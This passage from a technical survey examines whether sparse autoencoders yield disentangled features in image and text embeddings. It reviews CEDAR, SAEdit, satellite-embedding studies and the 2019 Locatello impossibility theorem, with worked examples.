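A latent can match an attribute merely because it responds to something that often appears with that attribute. In one SAE, the top four images for the latent that best matched "sports ball" were all tennis scenes, and one showed no ball. Klotz and colleagues therefore used an image generator to make pairs of photographs that differ in a single attribute, such as a solid or a spotted breast. They kept 2,933 pairs of birds and 2,534 pairs of scenes. Between the two photographs, latents matched to the added attribute should switch on and those matched to the removed one should switch off. Trained SAEs did clearly better on this test than untrained ones, which scored near zero.

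Here, adding latents beyond a certain point often weakened the SAEs' response to edits. For the TopK SAEs on CLIP embeddings of birds, matching improved up to 2,048 latents, but the response to edits peaked early and then fell sharply, so some of the better matches were probably coincidences. On scenes, the response of most SAE types peaked at roughly 512 to 1,024 latents. The decline was milder with DINOv2, and one SAE type responded best to bird edits at the largest sizes.

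In the same pairs, the group of latents matched to an attribute that the edit should have left alone still switched on or off in 21% of cases for birds and 12% for scenes. Klotz and colleagues regard these rates as low, but 21% is a lot if the attributes are supposed to be separate. Faulty edits account for part of it, and shared latents such as "yellow" would account for more.

### Rotating the embedding instead of widening it

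Kubaty, Marszałek and colleagues (2026), in *Conceptualizing Embeddings*, argue that much of the entanglement in image embeddings comes from badly chosen axes, so that an overcomplete code isn't needed. Their method, CEDAR, learns a rotation $U$ of the embedding $x$, keeps the $k$ coordinates with the largest absolute values, sets the rest to zero and rotates back:

$$\hat{x} = U^{\mathsf T}\,\Pi_k\big(U(x-b)\big) + b$$

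Here $b$ is the average embedding and $\Pi_k$ keeps $k$ coordinates. Training adjusts $U$ to reduce the reconstruction error. CEDAR turns a CLIP embedding of 768 numbers into another vector of 768 numbers, and without $\Pi_k$ no information is lost. Like any rotation, CEDAR cannot align its axes with attributes that overlap.

Kubaty and colleagues compared CEDAR with SAEs of 6,144 latents on CLIP embeddings of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For each method, they set small values to zero until a fixed share of the variance was unexplained. The table gives the average number of non-zero entries that remained. BatchTopK, a variant of TopK, fixes the average number of active latents instead of the number for each image. A Matryoshka SAE is also trained to reconstruct the embedding from its first few latents alone.

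| Method | Length of code | 25% unexplained | 30% unexplained | 35% unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEDAR | 768 | 11.5 | 5.4 | 2.7 |
| BatchTopK SAE | 6,144 | 4.2 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| TopK SAE | 6,144 | 7.0 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| Matryoshka SAE | 6,144 | 8.1 | 5.3 | 3.4 |
| ReLU SAE with L1 penalty | 6,144 | 27.3 | 13.7 | 6.8 |

CEDAR is competitive when the reconstruction is crude, but the best SAE needs fewer entries at every level of reconstruction quality, and its advantage grows from 1.7 times to 2.7 times as the reconstruction improves. The setup probably favoured CEDAR because it trained with about ten active coordinates, while the TopK and BatchTopK SAEs trained with 64 and 32 and were then evaluated with far fewer.

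In a study with 23 participants and eight images, people preferred CEDAR's lists of concepts to those of a Matryoshka SAE. In a separate study, 21 people rated captions that a language model had generated from sparse embeddings. Captions from embeddings sparsified along the original axes rarely described the picture, but captions from embeddings sparsified with CEDAR were almost as good as those from the full embedding.

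The caption result is good evidence that the choice of axes matters a lot. It doesn't show that width is unnecessary, because the participants never compared CEDAR with the BatchTopK SAE, which had the best reconstructions. The reconstruction results don't isolate the effect of width either, because the SAEs are eight times as wide and can also use directions that aren't perpendicular. Kubaty and colleagues didn't test an SAE with only 768 latents.

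### Width, axes and selection in satellite embeddings

Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026), in *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, come closer to separating these effects. They used two sets of embeddings, AlphaEarth and Tessera, which summarise a year of satellite images for every 10-metre square of land in 64 and 128 numbers respectively. The table shows how much of the variance SAEs explain with 16 active numbers, compared with principal components, the perpendicular directions of greatest variance.

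| Code | Directions available | Selection for each square | AlphaEarth | Tessera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 16 principal components | 16 | no | 70% | 52% |
| Largest 16 of all principal components | 64 or 128 | yes | 88% | 72% |
| SAE with random decoder directions | 1,024 | yes | 78% | 53% |
| Trained BatchTopK SAE | 1,024 | yes | 97% | 92% |

Choosing the 16 principal components separately for each square, without adding any directions, closes two thirds of the gap between the first row and the trained SAE on AlphaEarth, and half of it on Tessera. Choosing from 1,024 random directions works worse than choosing from 64 or 128 principal components. Training the directions adds 9 points on AlphaEarth and 20 on Tessera over selected principal components. Increasing the number of latents from 512 to 2,048 changes the result by less than one point.

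Most of the gain therefore comes from selection and well-chosen directions, and increasing the width beyond a few times the size of the embedding adds very little. It is still unclear whether increasing it up to that point helps, since even the smallest SAE had eight times as many latents as AlphaEarth has dimensions. Principal components are also a weak stand-in for CEDAR, whose rotation is trained for sparsity and might close more of the gap.

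Benson and colleagues also checked the latents against published maps, whose classes they sorted into 20 groups, such as water, cropland and forest. They counted a latent as aligned with a group if its AUROC reached 0.65 for distinguishing at least one class in the group from other squares. AUROC is the probability that the latent is higher on a random square of the class than on a random other square, with ties counting half. A typical AlphaEarth coordinate was aligned with 12 groups and a typical principal component with 9, so rotating the embeddings to their principal components barely helped. In a Matryoshka SAE, 88% of the latents were aligned with at most one group.

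That result is weak evidence of success for the SAE, because the SAE with random directions scored 89%. Sparsity produces such scores almost automatically. If a latent is active on a share $a$ of the squares in a class and nowhere else, its AUROC is $0.5 + a/2$, so it must be active on at least 30% of the class to count as aligned. With 16 of 1,024 latents active, the average latent is active on only 1.6% of all squares, so most latents are aligned with nothing. In the Matryoshka SAE, 80% of latents were aligned with no group and only 8% with exactly one. The label scores for text latents need the same comparison with random directions before anyone can credit them to the learned dictionary.

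The original coordinates also detected the groups better than the SAE latents did. When Benson and colleagues picked one coordinate or latent for each group, the mean AUROC was 0.84 for the coordinates and 0.75 for the latents. At a threshold of 0.60, 151 of the 159 map classes could be detected by at least one of AlphaEarth's 64 coordinates. The trained BatchTopK SAE, with 1,024 latents, detected 140 classes, and the SAE with random directions detected 129. Each of these two counts comes from a single training run.

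## Changing one attribute in a text-to-image prompt

The side effects of an edit are easier to see in a generated image than in search results, where editing the query reorders a list of documents. A text-to-image model uses a text encoder to turn each token of the prompt into an embedding. An image generator then starts from random noise and removes it over a series of steps, guided by the token embeddings. If the embeddings are edited and the noise is kept the same, any difference between the original picture and the new one comes from the edit.

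Embeddings also allow finer control than words, since there is no continuous range of phrases between "a man" and "a smiling man". The simplest method is to encode both phrases and move from one embedding towards the other. *SAEdit* (Kamenetsky, Dorfman and colleagues, 2025) shows how this fails with T5, a text encoder that several image generators use. In one example, moving along the raw difference between the embeddings made the edit too weak, and in another it altered unrelated parts of the scene.

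### The SAEdit procedure

Kamenetsky and colleagues trained an SAE on T5's output for about 800 million tokens from 12 million prompts. The SAE re-encodes each token's 4,096 numbers as 65,536 numbers, of which about 300 are non-zero. This stage needs no labels.

To find a direction for smiling, they encode every token of "a man" and "a smiling man" with the SAE. The smile could be recorded on any token, so they keep each latent's highest value across the tokens of a prompt. If this value is $s_i$ for latent $i$ in the source prompt and $t_i$ in the target prompt, they compute the ratio

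$$R_i = \frac{t_i}{s_i + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. They divide all the ratios by the largest one and keep the latents that exceed a threshold. In the edit direction, these latents have their values from the target prompt and all others are zero. The table shows an invented example with $\epsilon$ = 0.01 and a threshold of 0.5.

| Latent | "a man" | "a smiling man" | Ratio | Ratio divided by largest | Edit direction |
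|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man | 4 | 4.2 | 1.05 | 0.003 | 0 |
| Smile | 0 | 3 | 300 | 1 | 3 |
| Portrait | 0 | 0.4 | 40 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Neutral expression | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ratio is much higher for latents that the new word switches on than for latents it only strengthens. The direction has no negative entries, so this edit adds a smile without lowering "neutral expression".

A single pair of prompts gives a noisy direction, so Kamenetsky and colleagues had GPT-5 write 100 pairs for each attribute, such as "man eating cake" and "happy man eating cake". They stacked the 100 directions as the rows of a matrix and used singular value decomposition to find the single direction that best accounts for them all. Suppose that in each pair's direction, the smile latent has a value of 3 and one unrelated latent, different for every pair, has a value of 1. Each unrelated latent is then a third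 as strong as the smile latent in its own pair's direction, but only 1/300 as strong in the combined direction.

Finally, they add the direction $d$, scaled by a strength $\omega$, to the code of one token and decode the result:

$$e' = \mathrm{Dec}\big(\mathrm{Enc}(e) + \omega d\big)$$

Because only one token changes, the edit can age one person in a picture and leave the person next to them alone. The edit starts weak and grows exponentially stronger over the generator's steps, since the early steps settle the picture's layout.

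### A straight line in the dense space

As when O'Neill and colleagues steered searches, the decoder is linear, so editing the code only adds a fixed vector to the reconstruction. Writing $\hat{e}$ for the reconstruction without any edit,

$$e' = \hat{e} + \omega\, W_{\text{dec}}\,d = \hat{e} + \omega v$$

The vector $v = W_{\text{dec}}\,d$ has 4,096 numbers and is the same for every prompt. Changing the strength moves the embedding along a straight line. Anyone who knew $v$ could add it to a T5 embedding without an SAE. The results would differ only by SAEdit's small reconstruction error, which is present even at zero strength because SAEdit starts from $\hat{e}$ instead of $e$.

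The edit was therefore always available in the dense space, and the 65,536 latents only helped to find it. The raw difference between two embeddings is roughly a sum over every latent that changed. In the example, it contains 3 units of smile, 0.2 of man, 0.4 of portrait and −1 of neutral expression, and the threshold removes everything except the smile. Thresholding T5's own coordinates wouldn't isolate the smile, because each coordinate mixes many attributes.

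*Sparse Relaxed-Lasso Steering* uses the decoder's linearity to replace the hand-set threshold. It chooses a few latents with an L1 penalty, then re-estimates their sizes without it to correct the shrinkage the penalty caused.

Methods other than sparse coding can also clean up a direction. In the example with stray latents, a plain average of the 100 directions gives the same result as the singular value decomposition, and averaging works on dense embeddings too. Kamenetsky and colleagues tested the parts of their method on an "angry" edit. The direction from one pair preserved the person but was too weak. Combining many pairs made the edit strong enough but also changed the hair colour, the necklace and the texture of the dress. Increasing the strength gradually over the generator's steps fixed these side effects, and this doesn't require the SAE. All three versions used the SAE, so the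 test doesn't measure what the SAE contributes.

### How well the edits work

Kamenetsky and colleagues evaluated the edits on 63 generated pictures of people, with six or eight edits each, such as smiling, older or curly-haired. They measured preservation with LPIPS, which uses a neural network to compute a distance between two pictures that roughly tracks how different they look to people. They measured the strength of an edit by the increase in VQA score from the original picture to the edited one. This score is a vision-language model's estimate of how well a picture matches the target prompt. SAEdit did better than all its rivals when the two measures were plotted against each other.

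They also collected 390 judgements from people who compared SAEdit with one other method at a time. All the methods used the image generator Flux. Concept Sliders trains a small add-on to the generator for each attribute, and FluxSpace changes the generator's internal activations. Flux Kontext edits images according to written instructions. It has no setting for the strength of an edit, so Kamenetsky and colleagues varied either the wording or the guidance, which is how strongly the generator follows the prompt.

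| Rival | SAEdit preserved the picture better | SAEdit matched the prompt better | SAEdit preferred overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flux Kontext, varying guidance | 73% | 71% | 70% |
| Flux Kontext, varying wording | 60% | 68% | 70% |
| Concept Sliders | 71% | 67% | 71% |
| FluxSpace | 59% | 92% | 93% |

Each competing method was judged roughly 100 times, so the 59% and 60% are only about two standard errors above an even split. The other results are clear. But none of the competing methods adds a direction to T5's embeddings, so the study can't show whether SAEdit's direction is better than a well-made dense one.

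The plotted comparison included one method with dense directions, though for CLIP's text embeddings. In *Continuous, Subject-Specific Attribute Control in T2I Models by Identifying Semantic Directions*, Baumann, Krause and colleagues (2024) subtract the embedding of the noun in "a young person" from that of the noun in "an old person" and average the differences over many such pairs. The resulting directions work but often have side effects. For example, a direction for a vehicle's price also changed which way the car was facing. They therefore offer a second version that trains each direction using the image generator.

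*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (Ekin and Gandelsman, 2026) compares edits in the dense space with SAEdit more directly. Ekin and Gandelsman averaged the dense embedding differences over 100 pairs of prompts, using only the tokens that carry the attribute, and had a language model choose which tokens of the new prompt to edit. On Flux, their edits raised the VQA score by 0.38, compared with 0.18 for SAEdit. SAEdit's edits changed the image slightly more smoothly as the strength increased (0.36 against 0.39, lower is better) and stayed closer to the original picture.

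This result is evidence against needing an SAE, but it isn't conclusive. The test included changes to the style or the whole scene, such as turning a photograph into a cartoon or summer into winter. SAEdit often barely changed the picture in these cases, but Kamenetsky and colleagues had designed their evaluation around attributes of people. The dense method's score also depended heavily on which tokens Ekin and Gandelsman edited. It scored 0.15 when they edited only the first token and 0.44 when they edited every token, but editing every token changed much more of the picture.

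*From Activation to Intervention* (2026) found the opposite for edits to image embeddings of birds. A dense direction ruined the picture at low strength, while a sparse one allowed stronger edits and produced a larger response in the target latent. However, the dense direction was a gradient, the direction that raises the latent fastest from one particular picture. An average over many balanced examples is probably a stronger baseline.

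### What the prompt pairs and the generator decide

A sparse code can't correct biased prompt pairs. Ekin and Gandelsman show that if the young people in the prompts are mostly women and the old people mostly men, the age direction also changes gender. SAEdit should have the same problem, because a latent for "man" would be off in the source prompts and on in the target prompts, so it would pass the threshold along with the latent for "old". In both methods, the prompt pairs serve as labels for the attribute to isolate.

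Some side effects arise after the text encoder. When Kamenetsky and colleagues added a beard to a woman, the picture showed a man, and when they made a dog green, it looked like a cartoon. They suggest that the SAE can't fully separate concepts that the underlying model entangles. It's also possible that the beard direction is clean, but the generator draws a man because it has seen few bearded women. Ekin and Gandelsman describe a similar case where a generator drew five fingers even when the prompt specified six. Changing the SAE wouldn't fix this kind of error. Kamenetsky and colleagues also report that choosing latents by hand sometimes improves complicated edits, so the automatic threshold doesn't always select the best set.

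### Comparing an SAE direction with a raw embedding

*All-in-One Slider for Attribute Manipulation in Diffusion Models* doesn't subtract one prompt from another. Its SAE re-encodes 2,048 numbers from the text encoders of SDXL, another image generator, as 32,768 latents, of which 128 are active. To edit a prompt embedding $x$, it encodes a phrase for the attribute, such as "smile", and adds the decoded result:

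$$x' = x + \lambda\, W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathrm{Enc}(x_A)$$

The baseline adds $\lambda x_A$, where $x_A$ is the raw embedding of the phrase and $\lambda$ is the strength. A vision-language model graded the edits from 1 to 5 for accuracy, preservation and realism, and a face-recognition model checked whether the person still looked the same.

| Measure | Direction | Old | Smile | Makeup | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
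| Grade | Raw embedding | 3.79 | 4.22 | 3.96 | 3.99 |
| Grade | SAE | 4.05 | 4.27 | 4.29 | 4.20 |
| Same face | Raw embedding | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Same face | SAE | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.70 |

The paper concludes that SAE directions are purer than raw embeddings, but subtracting the decoder's bias $b$ could explain the result more simply. The SAE direction leaves out this bias, so it equals $\hat{x}_A - b$, where $\hat{x}_A$ is the reconstructed embedding of the phrase. The method uses all 128 active latents rather than selecting the ones for smiling. If the reconstruction is good, the main difference from the baseline is therefore the subtraction of $b$, which probably captures much of what all prompts have in common.

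For example, if the average embedding is (10, 0) and the phrase's embedding is (10, 1), adding a fifth of the raw embedding changes the prompt by (2, 0.2). Subtracting the average first reduces the change to (0, 0.2). This subtraction doesn't require an SAE, so the fair baseline would be the raw embedding minus the average.

The same paper compares its method with trained dense directions from Baumann and colleagues. For a smile alone, the dense direction did better than the SAE, with a grade of 4.40 against 4.26 and a face similarity of 0.70 against 0.64. When the edit combined old age with a smile, the SAE did clearly better, with a grade of 4.21 against 3.67 and a face similarity of 0.69 against 0.38. Combined edits are a harder test of separation because the side effects of each direction add up.

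### Naming the latents in advance

Supervised methods avoid searching for the right latents by assigning attributes to them before training. El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations*, did this for Stable Diffusion 3.5, an image generator that also uses T5. They wrote roughly 1,500 prompts from a fixed list of concepts, such as blond hair, a boat or a coffee cup, and gave each concept a block of ten latents. A block is zero when its concept is absent and has the same learned values in every prompt that contains the concept. Swapping brown hair for blond worked in every picture they inspected (more than 50), including combinations left out of the training prompts. They acknowledge that hair colour may be an easy case and that the edits sometimes changed other things.

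This model is simpler than its name suggests. Since a block always has the same values when its concept is present, it always adds the same vector $v_k$ to the reconstruction. The reconstructed embedding of a prompt is just the sum of the vectors for its concepts:

$$\hat{x} = \sum_{k\ \text{present}} v_k$$

Fitting these vectors is an ordinary linear regression of the embeddings on yes-or-no labels. One latent per concept could represent the same edits as ten, so the larger blocks that El Harzli and colleagues propose for finer separation wouldn't make it finer. Their result is good evidence that prompt embeddings are roughly additive, but it doesn't depend on an overcomplete code.

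*CASL* (He, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches by training an ordinary SAE and then using labels to align its latents with concepts. It scores edits on how specific they are and how well they preserve unrelated attributes.

Mahajan, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *TEVI*, instead keep the SAE's decoder fixed and train only the encoder. They trained a small CLIP model, with embeddings of 18 numbers, on pictures of handwritten digits that vary in six attributes, including colour, size and stroke thickness. These attributes have 26 values in total, such as "red" or "thin". The SAE has one latent for each value, and that latent's decoder direction is the CLIP text embedding of the value's name.

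| Method | Information about attributes that it needs |
|---|---|
| Kamenetsky and colleagues | 100 prompt pairs per attribute, after training the SAE |
| Ekin and Gandelsman | 100 balanced prompt pairs per attribute, with no SAE |
| *All-in-One Slider* | SAE training prompts written around 52 attributes, then one phrase per edit |
| El Harzli and colleagues | about 1,500 prompts with all their concepts listed |
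| Mahajan and colleagues, fixed decoder | the names of all 26 attribute values |

### Removing an attribute

Mahajan and colleagues tested whether zeroing an attribute's latents removes the attribute from the embedding. For each picture, they kept the latents for attributes that a caption mentioned and set the others to zero. They then classified the edited embedding by finding which possible value had the closest text embedding.

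| Attribute | Accuracy before editing | Latents kept | Latents zeroed | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke thickness | 92.9% | 97.8% | 35.4% | 33.3% |
| Swelling | 96.2% | 96.6% | 50.2% | 50.0% |
| Fracture | 92.8% | 97.5% | 50.5% | 50.0% |
| Size | 99.7% | 99.9% | 60.7% | 50.0% |
| Colour | 100% | 100% | 34.2% | 14.3% |

Removal was nearly complete for three of the attributes, but accuracy for colour stayed at more than twice chance. The test may also overstate the removal, because it reads the embedding with the same text embeddings that serve as decoder directions. A probe trained on the edited embeddings could find information that this readout misses.

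Zeroing a latent differs from a SAEdit edit because the encoder determines the size of the change for each input. Zeroing latent $i$ changes the reconstruction from $\hat{x}$ to $\hat{x} - z_i w_i$, where $w_i$ is the latent's fixed decoder direction. In the earlier two-dimensional example of tense, formality and sentiment, erasing the tense direction, (1, 0), from a positive sentence in the present tense turns (0.6, 0.8) into (0, 0.8), which damages the sentiment. Zeroing the SAE's tense latent, by contrast, changes nothing, because the encoder's threshold already keeps that latent at zero for this sentence.

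For photographs, Mahajan and colleagues let the SAE learn its own decoder and trained a small network to choose which latents to keep for a given caption. When a caption named two objects, they edited the photograph's embedding to keep one object at a time. The edited embedding was closer to the intended object in 79.4% of cases, compared with 55.6% when the network masked CLIP's original coordinates and 50% by chance. The original coordinates are a weak baseline, because masking might also have worked better after a rotation such as CEDAR's.

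The better selectivity didn't improve searches. With one set of detailed captions, the unedited embeddings ranked the correct caption first for 20.4% of photographs. Masking the SAE's latents raised this to 24.5%, about the same as masking the original coordinates (24.3%).

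## What disentanglement requires, and the 2019 proof that data alone cannot supply it

"Disentangled" had a fairly settled meaning before anyone applied it to sparse autoencoders. In 2013, Bengio and colleagues described data as the product of underlying factors of variation. A photograph of a chair, for instance, depends on the chair's shape and colour, the lighting and the camera's position. A disentangled representation separates these factors, so changing one factor changes one coordinate. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, call this the key intuition but add that no formal definition is widely accepted.

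In 2018, Higgins and colleagues defined disentanglement in terms of transformations instead of coordinates. Moving an object and recolouring it are independent transformations, because either can happen without the other. A representation is disentangled if it splits into parts and each kind of transformation changes only its own part. A part can have several dimensions. Hue, for example, is circular, so representing it smoothly takes two coordinates, which together count as one disentangled part.

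Definitions also differ on whether several coordinates may represent the same factor. Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, require only that each coordinate respond to at most one factor. A code with one coordinate for slight smiles and another for broad smiles meets this definition but fails a stricter one that also limits each factor to one coordinate.

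### Two programs that draw the same pictures

The theorem of Locatello and colleagues, which they presented at a conference in 2019, is about methods that learn from unlabelled data alone. Suppose a program draws discs of varying size $z_1$ and brightness $z_2$, measured relative to the average. The two are independent and normally distributed with variance 1, so their joint density is

$$p(z_1,z_2) = \frac{1}{2\pi}\,e^{-(z_1^2+z_2^2)/2}$$

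This density depends only on the distance from the origin, so rotating the axes doesn't change it. After a rotation by 45 degrees, the coordinates are

$$\hat z_1 = \frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt2}, \qquad \hat z_2 = \frac{z_2-z_1}{\sqrt2}$$

and these are again independent and normally distributed with variance 1. A second program could pick $\hat z_1$ and $\hat z_2$ at random, convert them to a size and a brightness, and draw the disc. Both programs produce exactly the same distribution of pictures. However, increasing the size by 1 changes both of the second program's coordinates by 0.71. A representation that recovers $z_1$ and $z_2$ is disentangled for the first program and entangled for the second, and no number of pictures can reveal which program drew them.

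This is easy to show with normal distributions, but the theorem covers any independent factors that have a probability density. If size and brightness are uniform between −1 and 1, a rotation turns their square of possible values into a diamond, which would be visible in the data. The proof therefore uses a curved map. It converts each factor to its percentile, converts the percentile to the matching value of a normal distribution, rotates, and then reverses the two conversions. The point (0.5, 0) has percentiles 75 and 50, which become 0.67 and 0 on the normal scale, then 0.48 and −0.48 after the rotation, and finally about (0.37, −0.37). The new coordinates are again independent and uniform between −1 and 1, yet each depends on both size and brightness. Infinitely many such maps exist whenever there are two or more factors.

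Locatello and colleagues conclude that disentanglement needs inductive biases, not that it is impossible in practice. Inductive biases are assumptions that lead a method to one answer among the many that fit the data. The data must also satisfy those assumptions, or the method will settle on a wrong answer.

### Over 12,000 models

Locatello and colleagues then tested how well existing assumptions worked. All six methods they tested were variants of the variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from it. A penalty during training pushes the codes towards a fixed distribution with independent coordinates. Some variants increase this penalty, and others directly penalise dependence between coordinates. They trained each method at six penalty strengths, from 50 random starting points (seeds), on seven sets of images with known factors.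 This produced 12,600 models, each with a code of ten numbers.

The choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, leaving 41% to the random seed. Because of the seed, a run with a poor setting often scored higher than a run with a good one.

It was also hard to tell a good run from a bad one without labels, because reconstruction error and other label-free measures showed no consistent relation to the disentanglement scores. Settings that worked on one set of images were of little help on another. When Locatello and colleagues chose a setting by its score and applied it to the same images with a new seed, it matched or beat a randomly chosen model in 80.7% of trials. The figure fell to 59.3% on different images, and to 54.9%, barely better than chance, when both the images and the score were different. *A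 Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer version of the study, also reports that the scores don't always agree on what counts as disentangled.

A variational autoencoder maps each image to a distribution of possible codes. Stronger penalties generally made the coordinates of codes sampled from these distributions less correlated, as their designers intended. But researchers normally use the mean of each distribution as the representation, and for most methods the coordinates of the mean became more correlated.

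Finally, Locatello and colleagues tested whether a classifier needs fewer labelled examples when it learns from disentangled codes. They divided its accuracy after 100 examples by its accuracy after 10,000 and found that higher disentanglement scores didn't reliably raise this ratio. They caution that few of their models were well disentangled, so better-disentangled models might still show a benefit.

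### How sparse autoencoders differ

SAEs make different assumptions from these methods, so the 2019 results don't carry over automatically.

| | Variational autoencoders in the 2019 study | Sparse autoencoders |
|---|---|---|
| Number of factors or features | far fewer than the dimensions of the data | more than the dimensions of the embedding |
| A typical input | has a value for every factor | contains only a few of the features |
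| From code to data | a neural network | a weighted sum of directions |
| Training favours | accurate reconstruction and independent coordinates | accurate reconstruction and few active latents |

Templeton and colleagues, for example, start from the superposition hypothesis, whereas the codes in the older work were shorter than the data.

The theorem is much less of an obstacle when the decoder is linear. A weighted sum of fixed directions can't undo the curved map that scrambled the two uniform factors. As Locatello and colleagues mention, a classical result shows that independent component analysis can recover independent factors from a linear mixture if they aren't normally distributed. An SAE, however, relies on sparsity rather than independence to choose between directions.

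The theorem as stated also doesn't cover sparse features, because it requires a probability density, and a feature that is exactly zero in 95% of inputs doesn't have one. But sparsity wouldn't be enough if the decoder could be any function. The curved map could mix the two features only in inputs where both are active, leaving the other inputs and the overall distribution unchanged. Sparsity can therefore identify features only when combined with a restriction such as linearity. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Dictionary Learning*, question whether linearity suits large models, whose representations may be inherently non-linear.

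### What "weakly disentangled" could mean

Several of the SAE papers discussed earlier use the word "disentangled" without comparing their features to known factors. O'Neill and colleagues put the word in their title, and the study of E5 sentence embeddings bases its claim mainly on the angles between decoder directions. Templeton and colleagues aim more modestly to break activations into "more interpretable pieces".

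One formal candidate for a weaker claim comes from Lachapelle and Lacoste-Julien (2022), in *Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity*. In the simplest case, the true factors $z$ are a linear function of the learned ones, $z = L\hat z + b$. Complete disentanglement means that each row and column of $L$ has exactly one non-zero entry, so the learned factors differ from the true ones only in order, scale and offset. Partial disentanglement means that $L$ has at least one zero but falls short of this. For tense, sentiment and formality, an example is

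$$L = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0\\ 0 & 1 & 0.5\\ 0 & 0.3 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

Tense has its own coordinate here, while sentiment and formality remain mixed. The definition is very broad, since a matrix with eight non-zero entries out of nine also qualifies.

The accompanying theorem predicts where the zeros will be, but it requires data recorded over time or under different actions. For example, if some action affects sentiment but not formality, the true sentiment won't depend on the learned formality coordinate. A fixed collection of embeddings includes no such actions. Lachapelle and Lacoste-Julien also assume no more factors than observed dimensions, which rules out superposition.

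Zheng and colleagues ask what can be recovered without actions, labels or a linear decoder. Suppose one measurement depends on tense and sentiment, and another on sentiment and formality. Under their conditions, all three factors can be separated from one another because the two measurements depend on different sets of factors. In a dense embedding, every coordinate may depend on every attribute. Without such differences, the result doesn't guarantee any separation.

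The looser definition of Whittington and colleagues probably suits SAEs best. It lets an attribute spread over several latents, which is common, but requires that no latent respond to more than one attribute, so a test could still show that an SAE does not meet it. The E5 latent for several unrelated things called Ajax is a counterexample if they count as separate attributes.

### Does sparsity find the right axes?

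The two-factor example also shows when a sparsity penalty leads to the true factors. Take two independent sources, each uniform between −1 and 1, and compare the true axes with axes rotated by 45 degrees. On the true axes, each coordinate has an average absolute value of 0.5, so the mean L1 norm is 1. On the rotated axes, the absolute values sum to

$$\frac{|z_1+z_2|+|z_2-z_1|}{\sqrt2} = \sqrt2\,\max(|z_1|,|z_2|)$$

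The larger of the two absolute values averages 2/3, so the mean L1 norm on the rotated axes is 0.94, and the penalty is lower there than on the true axes. If only one source is active at a time, the penalty is lower on the true axes, where the mean norm is 0.50 compared with 0.71 on the rotated ones.

TopK selection gives the same verdict. The table adds the mean squared error when only the coordinate with the largest absolute value is kept.

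| Sources | Axes | Mean L1 norm | Error keeping one coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always active | true | 1.00 | 0.17 |
| Both always active | rotated | 0.94 | 0.08 |
| One active at a time | true | 0.50 | 0 |
| One active at a time | rotated | 0.71 | 0.17 |

The sources don't need to be very sparse for the true axes to have the lower L1 penalty. If each source is active independently in a share $p$ of inputs, the mean L1 norm is $p$ on the true axes and about $1.41p - 0.47p^2$ on the rotated ones, so it is lower on the true axes whenever $p$ is below 0.88.

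This helps separate topics, since most texts aren't about astronomy or football. It helps less with attributes such as tense, which nearly every sentence has. Suppose an embedding's first coordinate is 1 for past tense and −1 for present, its second is 1 for positive sentiment and −1 for negative, and all four combinations are equally common. An SAE could start from a decoder bias of (−1, −1), meaning present and negative, and use one latent to add 2 for past and another to add 2 for positive. Each latent is active half the time, so the mean penalty is 2. The SAE could instead use four latents, each pointing at the corner of the square for one combination. One latent is then active at 1.41 for every sentence, so the penalty is 1.41. Both codes reconstruct the embedding exactly, but the one with the lower penalty has no latent for past tense.

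The embedding in this example was already disentangled, with one attribute per coordinate, but the wider code mixed the attributes. Extra width makes this possible, because the code for combinations needs four latents instead of two. Each added attribute doubles the number of combinations, so an SAE has enough latents for only some of them.

Whittington and colleagues found the same pattern in trained networks. When the data had six independent factors that always had a value, no strength of sparsity penalty they tried made neurons respond to single factors. The penalty did make neurons respond to single categories when the data had six categories and only one was present at a time.

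### Non-negative codes

Whittington and colleagues propose non-negativity and low energy, rather than sparsity, as the reason some neurons in the brain respond to a single factor. The energy of a code is the mean sum of its squared activities. Suppose again that two factors $e_1$ and $e_2$ are uniform between −1 and 1. A neuron that computes $0.8e_1 - 0.6e_2$ can fall to −1.4, so it needs a bias of 1.4 to stay non-negative. Its energy is its variance plus the square of its mean, or 0.33 + 1.96 = 2.29. A neuron that computes $e_1$ alone needs a bias of only 1, so its energy is 1.33. Mixing factors therefore raises the energy even when the variance is the same.

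Since the latents of a ReLU SAE are also non-negative, this result might seem to apply to them. But the theorem requires the code to be a linear function of the factors. Whittington and colleagues had left this condition out of their second theorem, which covers networks that see only a mixture of the factors, and they later corrected it with a counterexample. It rotates the factors by 45 degrees to get $u$ and $v$ and gives each a pair of neurons, one for positive values and one for negative values. Only one neuron in a pair is active at a time, so no bias is needed. The energy is then

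$$\mathbb{E}[u^2+v^2] = \mathbb{E}[e_1^2+e_2^2] = \tfrac23$$

This is half the energy of the best linear code with equally large readout weights, although every neuron mixes both factors. Coding each unrotated factor with a pair of neurons in the same way also takes an energy of 2/3, so minimizing energy doesn't favor the true axes over the rotated ones. An SAE can form these pairs, and its L1 penalty is lower for the rotated version. Non-negativity therefore isn't enough to separate attributes that are always active.

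The constraints may still help in practice. In experiments by Whittington and colleagues, non-linear networks with non-negative activity and penalties on both activity and weights learned to separate factors, though the corrected theorem doesn't explain why.

### When two sparse codes must agree

Researchers who study sparse dictionaries ask whether the data and the method determine the code at all, which is a narrower question than whether the code matches human attributes. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, call a sparse autoencoder (SAE) identifiable if separate training runs on unlimited data would give nearly the same decoder directions and codes, apart from the order and sign of the latents. This definition doesn't refer to true features, so anyone can test it by training twice and comparing the results.

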